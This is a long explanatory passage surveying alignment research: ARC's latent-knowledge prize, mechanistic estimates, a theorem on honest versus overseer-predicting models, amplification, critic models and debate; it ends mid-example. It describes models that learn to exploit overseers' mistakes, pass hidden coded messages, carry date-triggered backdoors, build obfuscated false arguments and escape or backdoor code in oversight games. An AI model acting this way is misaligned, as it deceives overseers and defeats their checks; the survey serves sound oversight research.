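### What 197 proposals added

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new proposals. It received 197 and awarded a total of $274,000, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. The prizes went to proposals that dealt with every counterexample ARC had listed so far. ARC then described new counterexamples, so winning a prize didn't mean that a proposal worked. Most entries explored ideas that ARC had already considered, which surprised the organisers.

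One group of entries proposed rewarding reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state, because the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the film is the same. But a reporter can use that state as a *random seed*, the arbitrary starting number a computer uses to generate random numbers. Suppose a thousand situations have the same film, an overseer would put the chance of a theft in each at 10%, and 100 of them contain a theft. The reporter uses the predictor's activations to choose 100 situations more or less at random and reports a theft in each. Its answers depend heavily on the internal state, but only about ten of those hundred reports are right. In training, where overseers are confident, the random choice almost never affects the answer, so the reporter still gets full marks.

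Random answers are not useful, so other entrants proposed rewarding a reporter for answers that help a second AI with a task such as guessing the predictor's activations. But the reporter could pass information in code, through its choice of words or through made-up answers about things no overseer can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. Restricting the wording and checking for consistency would make such a code harder to use. ARC awarded prizes in this group because it could defeat the better versions only by making an additional pessimistic assumption.

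A third idea was to develop the reporter and the predictor together, in small steps. For a very simple predictor, the direct translator may well be the easiest reporter to learn, and at each later step a small update to an honest reporter might be easier than a switch to a human simulator. ARC noted that many machine learning researchers have a similar hope, that a system trained to be honest early will stay honest. The breaker's counterexample requires the predictor to acquire a completely new way of making predictions at some point. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules, one can predict the future cell by cell or by following "gliders", patterns that travel across the grid. If a predictor that works with cells starts to use gliders as well, the reporter must also learn to translate from gliders, and adding a human simulator for the new part may be easier.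 The resulting reporter would be a mixture that answers honestly or not depending on how the predictor stores the fact in question.

Some entrants wanted to detect a human simulator by checking whether the reporter contains a model of a person. They reasoned that if it does, other programs should be able to extract that model and use it to predict people. ARC replied that programs can be *obfuscated*, or scrambled so that they still run but nobody can tell how they work.

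Almost all these counterexamples assume that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating. If the assumption is false for real predictors, many of the proposals might work well enough. The contest involved no measurements, so it could not show whether the assumption holds for them.

### From reporters to explanations

ARC's later research is less about reporters and more about explaining why a neural network does what it does. In the SmartVault, the camera normally shows a diamond because there is one in front of it, but after tampering it shows a diamond for another reason. Someone who understood the usual reason could notice when it no longer applied, without asking the model. ARC calls this *mechanistic anomaly detection*.

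Work on this idea has not got far. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 personal account by one of its researchers, reports that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that the center has mostly set it aside for now. The center works mainly on *mechanistic estimates*, which predict a network's average behaviour from the numbers inside it, without assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

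The account illustrates the difference with prime factors. Suppose someone wants to know what fraction of the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. They check a thousand and find that 520 do (an invented count). Ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 52%. A mechanistic estimate starts from a reason to expect 50% and treats the thousand results as information about those thousand numbers only. Because they are such a tiny part of a billion, the estimate hardly moves. This caution makes more sense for a model's behaviour than for prime numbers, because training selected the behaviour to look good to people. Good behaviour on the examples people have seen is therefore poor evidence about the rest.

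In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Sampling in earlier years would not reveal the problem, but an estimate based on the model's internals might. Hilton's team tried several methods on small language models with one to four layers.

By 2026 ARC had an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of network more efficiently than sampling does. This result holds on average over networks with random weights. Trained networks are far from random, so the method needs information about their structure, and according to the 2026 account, ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of that type. ARC expects to have to track a network's structure as it develops throughout training. One reason is that most cryptographers believe a finished program can be obfuscated beyond analysis,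 a problem that defeated some of the prize entries.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique by a former ARC researcher, argues that even a good explanation of why a model scores well could omit a hidden scheme that contributes nothing to the score. Explaining everything the model does would cover the scheme, but it would also mean spending effort on countless irrelevant details.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026), who is returning as executive director, describes the organisation's plan as two bets. The first, which Christiano thinks very likely to be true, is that every surprising result of a computation has an explanation. The second, which Christiano thinks less than 50% likely, is that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network was. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes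 its researchers obsolete. The plan is mainly a backup for the 20 to 30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control stop working before AI is broadly superhuman. Christiano wants a backup because training on behaviour can't penalise a model that behaves well only to avoid penalties.

### What the 2026 theorem proves

Friedl and colleagues expressed a version of that worry mathematically. They use *causal influence diagrams*, which are Bayes nets that also include an agent's decisions and the rewards it tries to maximise. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent can see that variable when it decides. For example, astronomers had inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before any of them knowingly observed it. Once Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846, a diagram of his decisions would have an arrow from Neptune.

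In the example where a model learns to judge code from an engineer's labels, Y is whether the code works, E is the engineer's verdict, and D is the model's answer. The reward is 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise. In the diagram, arrows run to the reward from D and E, but not from Y. If circumstances change, for example because people start submitting code with carefully hidden faults, the probabilities in the diagram change too.

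Friedl and colleagues draw one diagram of the world and another of the world as the model believes it to be. A truthful answer matches the first, and an honest one gives the most probable value of Y according to the second. For example, a football referee might ignore a linesman's correct signal and disallow a good goal because of a mistaken belief that the linesmen have taken bribes. The decision is honest, but it is wrong because the referee's diagram is wrong, even though the referee had all the necessary information.

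*Theorem 4.1* gives conditions under which honest and truthful answers coincide. It relies on an earlier result, by Richens and Everitt, that an agent which does nearly as well as possible under every change of circumstances must have an accurate causal picture of the world. If δ is the most by which the model's average reward ever falls short of the best possible, then

the model's probability for the true answer ≥ 1 − Cδ,

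where C is a constant that depends on the diagram. Once Cδ is below one half, the true answer is the model's best guess. The theorem also requires that the model be "in a position to correctly guess", and the paper's appendix shows that this is equivalent to the evidence settling the question with probability 1. That covers many questions about code. It excludes most forecasts.

*Theorem 5.1* covers an engineer whose mistakes the model can learn. A mistake is learnable if, given what the model sees, the engineer's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Suppose the model can recognise a certain timing fault, and the engineer passes code with that fault 70% of the time. Answering "correct" scores 0.7 on average and answering "faulty" scores 0.3, so the best policy is to give the wrong answer. A robustly capable model always finds the best policy, so it will predict the engineer's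 verdict.

If the engineer missed the fault only 30% of the time, honest answers would be rewarded more often. But if all the misses occurred in files of more than 500 lines, a model that noticed this could say "faulty" for short files and "correct" for long ones, and get more reward than an honest model. So the more a model understands about its overseer, the more of the overseer's mistakes it can learn to predict.

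*Theorem 5.2* covers the case where the engineer labels every training example correctly but would be wrong about some code outside the training set. As with the two reporters in the SmartVault, two goals then fit the training data perfectly: giving the best guess about the code, and giving the engineer's verdict. By the theorem, a training strategy that is *indifferent* between robustly capable models may produce the one that predicts the engineer's verdict.

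Adding the difficult code to the training set would not solve this if the same engineer has to label it. The engineer's mistakes would then be in the training data, and if they were learnable, Theorem 5.1 would apply instead.

### How much the theorem rules out

Theorem 5.2 relies mainly on the assumption that the training strategy is indifferent. Friedl and colleagues define a strategy as indifferent between two models if, *for all the developers know*, it may produce either one. If training may produce any model that does perfectly on the examples, and a model that predicts the engineer does perfectly on them, then training may produce that model. Because the definition concerns what the developers know, an algorithm might have a strong tendency towards honesty and still count as indifferent if nobody had established that tendency. In the abstract, they make the broader claim that no strategy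 based on feedback and behaviour alone produces an honest agent with certainty. That follows from the theorem only if every such strategy is indifferent.

The words "with certainty" also limit what the theorem shows. It would hold whether training produced the evaluation simulator 99 times in a hundred or once in a billion, so it doesn't show how likely that outcome is. It follows from a more general result in the same paper, that if two goals fit the training equally well, training may instil the wrong one. By the same reasoning, nobody can guarantee that a program trained on sums below a million has learned addition, since it might have learned "add, unless the total exceeds a million". People rarely worry about that because the alternative is contrived and nothing pushes training towards it. Predicting the overseer is not contrived, because it is exactly what training rewards, and every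 learnable mistake in the labels favours it. These reasons, which are not part of the proof, make the theorem more worrying for honesty than for arithmetic.

The proofs also assume that the model and the developers share the same variables. This removes ontology mismatch, so the impossibility result holds even in what should be the easier case. The assumption limits Theorem 4.1 more, because without shared variables "the most probable value of Y" may have no meaning inside the model. Friedl and colleagues say that even defining the problem could then be difficult. Theorems 4.1 and 5.1, but not Theorem 5.2, also require that the model's answer affect nothing except its reward. In the SmartVault, the reporter's answers determine which plan the AI carries out, so Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 don't strictly apply there.

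Theorem 5.2 doesn't apply to a strategy that gives developers a reason to expect one capable model over another, such as a known bias in learning. If experiments showed that training on easy questions reliably produces honest answers to hard ones, developers would have reason to expect an honest model, even though their feedback still depended only on behaviour. The theorem also doesn't apply if the evaluator never makes a mistake anywhere, which is roughly the position of someone who checks a proof in Lean. A strategy can also use the model's internals. Friedl and colleagues suggest that researchers use interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, to provide feedback.

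The penalties on reporters also depend on a model's internals, so they too can favor one reporter over another. That alone does little to ensure honesty, because the penalty can favor the wrong reporter. With a trillion variables in the invented example above, the complexity penalty favors the human simulator.

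## Amplification and recursive reward modelling

Penalties on the reporter are meant to favour one of two reporters that fit the labels equally well. Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, both proposed in 2018, are meant to improve the labels instead. In both methods, the overseer gets help from models that have already learned easier tasks.

### Splitting a question into parts

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed *iterated amplification*. A person, H, gets a question that is too hard to answer alone. H splits it into smaller questions, copies of the current model X answer those, and H combines the results into one answer. The developers then train X to give that answer directly, and the improved X helps H in the next round. In short,

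the next X imitates Amplify(H, X),

where Amplify(H, X) is H working with several copies of X. At first X answers at random, so it can learn only what H can answer unaided. After that H can use it on slightly harder questions, X learns to answer those too, and the cycle continues. To save H's time, a second model learns how H splits questions and combines answers, and does most of that work.

Suppose a company wants to know whether a 300,000-line program is safe to run, and nobody has time to read it all. In the first round, H considers whether the module that handles network traffic sends out private data. H asks X which functions open a connection, where each one connects to, and what it sends. X can handle questions about single functions because H can answer those alone and X has learned to copy the answers. X's answers show that the module sends only a version number to the manufacturer's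 website, so H answers "no". After training on many cases like this, X can answer a question about a whole module in one step.

In the second round, H considers the whole program. H asks whether the network module sends out private data, whether the file module can delete anything outside its own folder, and whether the updater checks where new code comes from before installing it. If the answers are reassuring, H concludes that the program is safe, and X trains on that conclusion. H reads no code in this round. X doesn't have to split the question into parts as H did, and may learn a quicker method that looks at the program as a whole.

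### Helping to judge instead of helping to answer

In ordinary reward modelling, a person scores a model's work, a second model learns to predict the scores, and the first model trains to get a high predicted score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) suggested doing this recursively. An unaided person trains a model A₁ on an easy task. A₁ then helps the person score A₂, A₂ helps score A₃, and so on.

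For the program, A₁ might receive a single function and a claim about it, such as "this never writes outside its folder", and look for an input that makes the claim false. The person can easily score A₁ by running the input. At the second level, A₂ studies the whole program and writes a safety report. The person can't judge the report just by reading it, but A₁ can test its claims function by function. The person uses those tests to score the report, and A₂ trains on the scores.

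A₂ may look for faults in ways the person would never have thought of, as long as the person can recognise a good report. The method therefore assumes that judging work is easier than doing it. Leike and colleagues give the example of a novel, where an assistant that summarises the plot or checks the grammar has a much easier job than the author. They acknowledge that the assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, because checking a bare "safe" takes as much effort as working out the answer. If the person also asks for an explanation, judging the answer is usually easier than producing it.

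The help also has to cover everything that matters. If no assistant ever checks the updater, ignoring it doesn't lower A₂'s reward. Leike and colleagues suggest having one model propose how to divide up the evaluation and another point out what the division omits.

Both methods still reward a model for predicting the overseer's conclusions. They are meant to give the overseer enough help to work out everything relevant that the model knows.

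### From toy problems to real people

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested amplification on five toy problems, with a fixed program in place of the person. In one, the model sees where each of 64 items goes when someone shuffles them, and has to say where an item will be after, say, 40 identical shuffles. The program splits this by asking where the item is after 20 shuffles, then where an item starting from there ends up after 20 more. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on correct answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of splitting per problem, while training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. But every problem came with a known way to split it, so the experiment didn't test whether people can split real questions.

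The methods are hard to test on people because, if a model knows more than everyone, nobody can tell whether the overseers got the right answer. *Sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, avoids this by using a model whose ability lies between that of ordinary people and experts. The ordinary people try to get good answers from the model without expert help, and the experts then mark the results.

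Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), with an answer key instead of experts. Participants could chat with a model while they answered specialised exam questions, or questions about a long story they had only five minutes to look at.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
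| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than either people or the model alone. They learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic, and some asked about each option in a fresh conversation to check whether its answers were consistent. But each task had only four participants, after Bowman and colleagues excluded one from each group for doing too well unaided. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which strategies worked, an advantage the overseers of a superhuman model would not have.

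Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) later reanalysed the exam data in *Confirmation bias*, with less encouraging results. Participants were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. Much of the gain may have come from participants simply answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. That strategy stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows.

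Recchia and colleagues then gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Most of these people could barely answer the questions better than chance. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who had questioned it were right 71% of the time. Reading the model's arguments for both answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall. In a second experiment, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

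Even high accuracy can be misleading. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that because today's models are mostly truthful, a judge who accepted all of a strong model's answers would score better than a weak judge using any oversight method. But that judge would offer no protection against a deceptive model.

Sandwiching is still in use. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), for instance, non-experts guide a model that writes software requirements, and experts do the grading.

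### Critics and fact-checkers

A model that criticises another model's work is close to the first assistant in recursive reward modelling. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to point out flaws in summaries. People who saw these criticisms found about 50% more flaws, and the criticisms also helped with summaries that people had written to mislead.

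OpenAI's CriticGPT applied the idea to computer code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to hide subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and describe each one, so the researchers would know what a good critic should find. CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than paid reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the language and spent around 50 minutes on each piece of code. On mistakes ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's criticism to a person's 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it reported fewer of these, and caught about as many real bugs as it did alone.

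In that experiment, the person's contribution was mostly to reject false alarms. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for a way to make people more useful. An AI fact-checker correctly judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences written by Google's model Gemini, while individual people were right about 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least sure, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. Giving people just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and also showing them the web pages and quotations the AI had found raised it to 91.3%.

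When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they tended to follow its mistakes. When Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment after the raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and showing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made people less accurate. The approach needs a group of questions on which people still do better than the AI, and a way to find them. The study used the AI's own confidence to find them, which assumes that the AI reports its confidence honestly.

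People might also check a critique of an answer instead of the answer itself. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes that criticising a critique is easier than writing one, and reports that people evaluated answers more accurately this way with similar effort.

Companies do not seem to rely on these methods yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) says there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

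### Knowledge that doesn't split

Suppose the updater in the 300,000-line program accepts new code only from the address in a settings file, and the network module can write to that file. H asked about each module separately and correctly learned that the updater checks where code comes from and that the network module doesn't leak private data. But together the two modules let an outsider install anything. To catch this, H would have to ask about the combination, and a program with 100 modules has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

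H can ask the copies of X which combinations look dangerous, so this problem may be manageable. It is harder if X can recognise dangerous code but can't say what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues looked for knowledge of this kind by comparing how well a model could tell that an answer had a flaw with how well it could name the flaw. They found no clear trend of the second ability catching up with the first in larger models, and concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they can't or don't put into criticisms. Their models are old now, but an assisted overseer would miss this kind of knowledge.

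Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei reply that splitting a question doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, X still has something to learn from them. Human organisations outperform individuals in many fields despite office politics and conflicting incentives, and copies of X trained only to answer their questions should not have those problems. For this reply to work, some way of splitting has to beat a single copy at every stage. If X's best answer comes from a hunch that nobody can break down, H can ask X the whole question and accept the hunch, but then X learns nothing new. If H rejects the hunch, training teaches X to give a worse answer.

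*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses questions too broad for any one expert. A specialist who can't name the right answer may still be able to rule out a wrong one. The paper shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from many such judgments, but the method still requires someone who knows each part of the subject.

### Mistakes that build up

Suppose each answer depends on five smaller answers, all of which have to be right. If the answers at the bottom are right 99% of the time and mistakes are independent, the next level is right 95% of the time, the one above it 78%, and the one above that 28%. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei saw this in their toy problems, where accuracy fell slightly with each level of splitting.

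Leike and colleagues call it an open question whether errors accumulate. They suggest using several models at once, or training models to look for mistakes. If each level corrected enough of the errors from the level below, one could argue by induction that the first model is sound, each sound model helps to produce another, and so the whole hierarchy is sound. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of amplification in which the person, with the model's help, also inspects the model during training. But these checks help only if the checkers don't all make the same mistake.

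Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on the problem. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or see through an opponent. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400)).

Engels and colleagues gave each model one rating for overseeing and another for playing the opponent. They worked out how these ratings rise with a model's general ability, measured by its rating on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena. From this they estimated how often oversight would succeed against an opponent rated 400 points higher on Chatbot Arena. They assumed the best possible number of intermediate levels, with each model overseeing a slightly stronger one.

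| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue opposite sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find and vote out the one secret enemy in the group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice that someone has altered a program to fail on a chosen input | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate's figure looks much better than the others partly because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. Larger gaps generally made success less likely.

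Intermediate levels can help or hurt, because every level has to succeed. Suppose the opponent is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, and each point of general ability adds one point to a model's ratings for both overseeing and evading. If a model is equally good at both, a single overseer succeeds 1% of the time, while four levels with gaps of 200 points succeed only 0.3% of the time. If a model is 800 points better at overseeing than at evading, one overseer succeeds 50% of the time and four levels succeed 88% of the time. So a long chain helps only on tasks where, at equal ability, catching a fault is easier than hiding one.

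In three of the games, greater general ability improved overseeing more than it improved the opponent's play. Backdoor Code was the exception, mainly because stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot. These are estimates for simple games. Engels and colleagues measured single matches and calculated the results for longer chains, and the opponents were ordinary models instructed to play a part.

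### Perfect assistants that still fall behind

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano and colleagues expected part of the problem to remain even with perfect assistants, because of the resources this approach would require. They illustrated this with the two protein-folding systems mentioned earlier.

The SmartVault's predictor learned by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors, whether or not the adjustments make sense to anyone. The overseers and their assistants learn by proposing hypotheses, running experiments and weighing arguments, which Christiano and colleagues loosely call "doing science". There is no particular reason to expect both processes to discover the same things with the same amount of computing.

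Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only slightly more resources than training the predictor. Within that limit, the assistants may never discover the fact about transistors behind the attack described earlier, and then even labels made with their help would not rule out the human simulator.

One reply is to devote more resources to explanation. Developers might accept this if explanation takes twice the resources of prediction, but they probably won't if it takes a thousand times as much. Christiano and colleagues argue only that a large gap is plausible, and they don't estimate its size. Overseers may also not need to know everything the predictor knows. They can reject a plan once they learn that the camera will show a false picture, even if nobody can follow the physics. But this works only if the assistants can establish the tampering without first discovering how it works.

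*Imitative generalisation* is a more ambitious reply, which gives gradient descent the job of improving human knowledge. It has three steps:

1. Define a space of possible changes to what people believe. One can picture each change as a set of notes that people would read and accept.
2. Train a model to predict what people, with AI assistants, would forecast if they had accepted a given set of notes. Nobody could ask real people to try every set.
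3. Search for the notes that lead to the best forecasts.

For the SmartVault, the notes might explain how a certain pattern of signals corrupts a camera's memory. People who read them could recognise the attack on the transistors and label it correctly, so a reporter that relied on ordinary human science would now get some labels wrong.

This would work only if searching through notes found knowledge with about as little computation as gradient descent needs to find it in a network, and the proposal doesn't guarantee that. The notes also have to keep people's existing concepts. Given the ontology mismatch described earlier, the notes that give the best forecasts might replace "diamond" and "robber" with concepts nobody has a name for. People who used those notes could predict every frame of the film and still not know whether the diamond was there.

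## Debate: the rules and what has been proved

Splitting a question into parts can miss a fault that lies in a combination of parts, as when the network module could rewrite the updater's settings. Debate adds a second model that gains by pointing out such faults. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the following game for two models and a human judge:

1. Both models see a question, and each states an answer. They may give the same one.
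2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and decides which model said the most useful true thing.
4. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses.

The models train by playing against copies of themselves, much as AlphaZero learned to play Go. Another model can learn to predict the judge's decisions, so people don't have to judge every game. After training, developers can skip the argument and use the opening answer.

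For the 300,000-line program, one model might answer "safe" and the other "unsafe, because an outsider can install code through the updater". The first replies that the updater accepts code only from the address in the settings file. The second says that the network module can write to that file, and the first denies it. The judge now has to read only the few lines where the network module opens the file. A full case for or against the program would cover every module and every combination of modules, but the debate follows one line of argument to the point where the two models still disagree.

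The proposal depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a model does best by telling the truth, because a capable opponent will expose a lie. A human simulator that predicted only the judge's first impression would do badly, since the opponent can change that impression. In the SmartVault example, an opponent that could read the same predictor would gain by telling the judge about the hacked camera. Irving and colleagues treated the premise as something to test in each setting. They also wanted judges to reward a model for admitting ignorance if it could defend the admission, because a question too hard for debate might otherwise produce a misleading answer.

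### What a limited judge could settle in principle

To see how much an opponent might help, Irving and colleagues replaced the person with a fast computer program, J, which outputs 1 to accept an answer and 0 to reject it. Suppose one model makes a statement x in support of its answer to a question q, and the opponent replies with y. The answer survives if

there is an x such that, for every y, J(q, x, y) = 1.

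Each further exchange adds another "there is" and another "for every", and generally lets J settle harder questions. If the number of statements can grow with the size of the question, a fast judge watching perfect players can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer using memory that grows only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the question, however long it takes. With one model making one statement, the judge can settle only questions whose answers have short, easily checked proofs.

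For example, suppose the question is how many prime numbers are below 1,024. The correct answer is 172, but Alice (the later papers' name for the first model) claims 173. Alice must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 173. The correct counts are 97 and 75, so at least one of Alice's is wrong. Bob, the opponent, picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice splits it in the same way. After ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and J tests whether it is prime. For a range of about a billion numbers, the game takes 30 rounds, and J still only has to do some addition and test one number.

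A human judge might even be able to check a step without knowing what its words mean. Suppose both models agree that the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who has never heard of a functor can still see that the free functor must be unique. Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy. They weren't sure that people could follow such steps through a long debate, or that debaters could express all good reasoning in this form.

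The theorem also assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. To win the argument about primes, Bob must know which half Alice has miscounted, so he must be able to count the primes. Real models have limited computing power, and sometimes they can tell that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people, mostly about physics problems. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a way to win. For example, a debater could say something ambiguous and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. To prevent this, they proposed letting the opponent cross-examine an earlier saved copy of the debater, which would not know what had been said since. But they found no rule that dealt with *obfuscated arguments*, which are false arguments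 whose flaw neither debater can feasibly find.

In one example, Alice and Bob debate whether a number N is prime. N is hundreds of digits long and is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know that N is not prime, because a quick test can show this without revealing its factors. Finding the factors is much harder, and the security of RSA encryption depends on that difficulty. Alice nevertheless claims that N is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of N into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor. One of the two statements is false, but Bob can't tell which. If he picks one at random, Alice splits that range in the same way, and almost every debate ends at a number that doesn't divide N, so the judge repeatedly sees Alice proved right.

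Bob can honestly reply that one of the steps must be wrong, though he doesn't know which. But a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long, correct argument, so the judge can't simply accept the reply.

Barnes and Christiano thought that a judge could learn to recognise this trick, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. The physics debates were more worrying because, as far as they could tell, a debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying, and they found no reliable way to tell these arguments from honest ones. To build one, the dishonest debater picks a smaller claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, assumes it, and repeats. After many repetitions, a wrong answer rests on a large number of plausible claims, many of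 them false, and the debater doesn't need to know which.

They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would probably find a flaw when the argument is wrong. The argument must be either short or robust enough to fail only if many of its steps are wrong. They thought many important decisions have no argument of either kind, and that amplification has the same problem. They also pointed out that experts can justifiably be 90% confident of an answer much more often than they can justify that confidence to a layperson step by step. The expert may be relying on experience of many similar cases. Much of what a model learns in training is probably like that too.

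### Writing out every step

The first repair removes the need to search for a hidden flaw. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), Alice writes out the whole argument, Bob names one step as wrong, and a person checks only that step. The method assumes that both models can predict how a person would judge each step, which lets Bob find the mistake.

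The method is "doubly efficient" because it saves work for both the honest debater and the judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to work through the argument, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, the number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is.

They also accounted for disagreement between people. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study because of its methods. Alice estimates that 75% of people would say the study has a clear methodological flaw. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. Small errors in many such estimates can add up to a wrong conclusion, so the number of human judgments needed grows with K², where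 K is the most by which an error in individual judgments can be multiplied in the final answer. If K is as large as the number of steps, having people check every step would take fewer judgments.

The main drawback, however, is that the full argument has to exist in a form that people could check. For the 300,000-line program, Alice would have to document why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The original game was attractive largely because the debaters could skip this. The method doesn't work for knowledge that a model can't turn into such a complete argument.

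### Putting probabilities on the parts

Prover-estimator debate, which appeared in 2025, returns to splitting a question step by step. In a July 2026 revision of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues corrected an error in the main theorem.

Alice is the *prover*, who answers the question and breaks the argument into parts. Bob is the *estimator*, who says how likely each part is to be true and how the parts' chances are related. Alice then picks a part where Bob's probability is supposedly wrong, says whether it is too low or too high, and breaks that part down further. At the last level people judge the answer, and Alice receives

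direction × (correct answer − Bob's probability),

where the direction is +1 for "too low" and −1 for "too high", and the correct answer is 1 for true and 0 for false. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

Suppose Alice's argument needs all ten of its parts to be true, but exactly one is false and neither model can tell which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false, so the argument fails. Alice picks a part and says that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 if the part is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing. In the original game Bob had to find the flaw in Alice's argument, but now Alice has to find a flaw in Bob's probabilities, and Bob wins if neither of them can find one.

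Unfortunately, Bob can also use this strategy against an honest argument. If all ten parts are true, Bob can still call each of them 90% likely and say that exactly one is false. Bob is then completely wrong about the conclusion while being only slightly wrong about each part. To rule this out, the guarantee for honest provers requires a *stable* argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part's answer is wrong with probability at most ε,

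probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε.

When a conclusion needs all ten parts, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each part can be enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong. The earlier version mistakenly defined ρ using conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that a part is true given the answers to other parts. The corrected version uses each part's overall probability.

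The theorem has two halves. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can do well. If Alice can answer every part correctly and the argument is stable, Alice earns on average at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels, whatever Bob does. *Soundness* limits what a dishonest prover can earn. For any strategy of Alice's, some strategy of Bob's keeps Alice's average earnings to at most

(share of questions Alice answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

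where η is an error that Bob can shrink by using more computation. With ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest Alice earns at least 1/256. An Alice who is right about 80% of questions earns at most 1/320 plus η. So honesty pays better, provided η is small compared with these already small amounts.

Soundness doesn't require stability. The rules may reject a correct argument if it is unstable, but they don't reward provers for defending false answers with unstable arguments.

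This theorem is still far from a working training method. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs Bob with a procedure that needs the correct answers at every step, so nobody could run it. The bound on Bob's computation also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts at each level, and this factor is about a billion for ten parts. Soundness holds only on average over many questions, with a Bob designed to answer one particular Alice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that Alice always trains against a well-prepared opponent.

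### Ninety-nine papers

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, built on prover-estimator debate and found simpler rules with stronger guarantees. In their example, an AI has carried out a social science project, and Alice defends one of the project's statistical assumptions. Everyone agrees that the assumption is justified if a majority of the 99 relevant published papers are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 meet both conditions.

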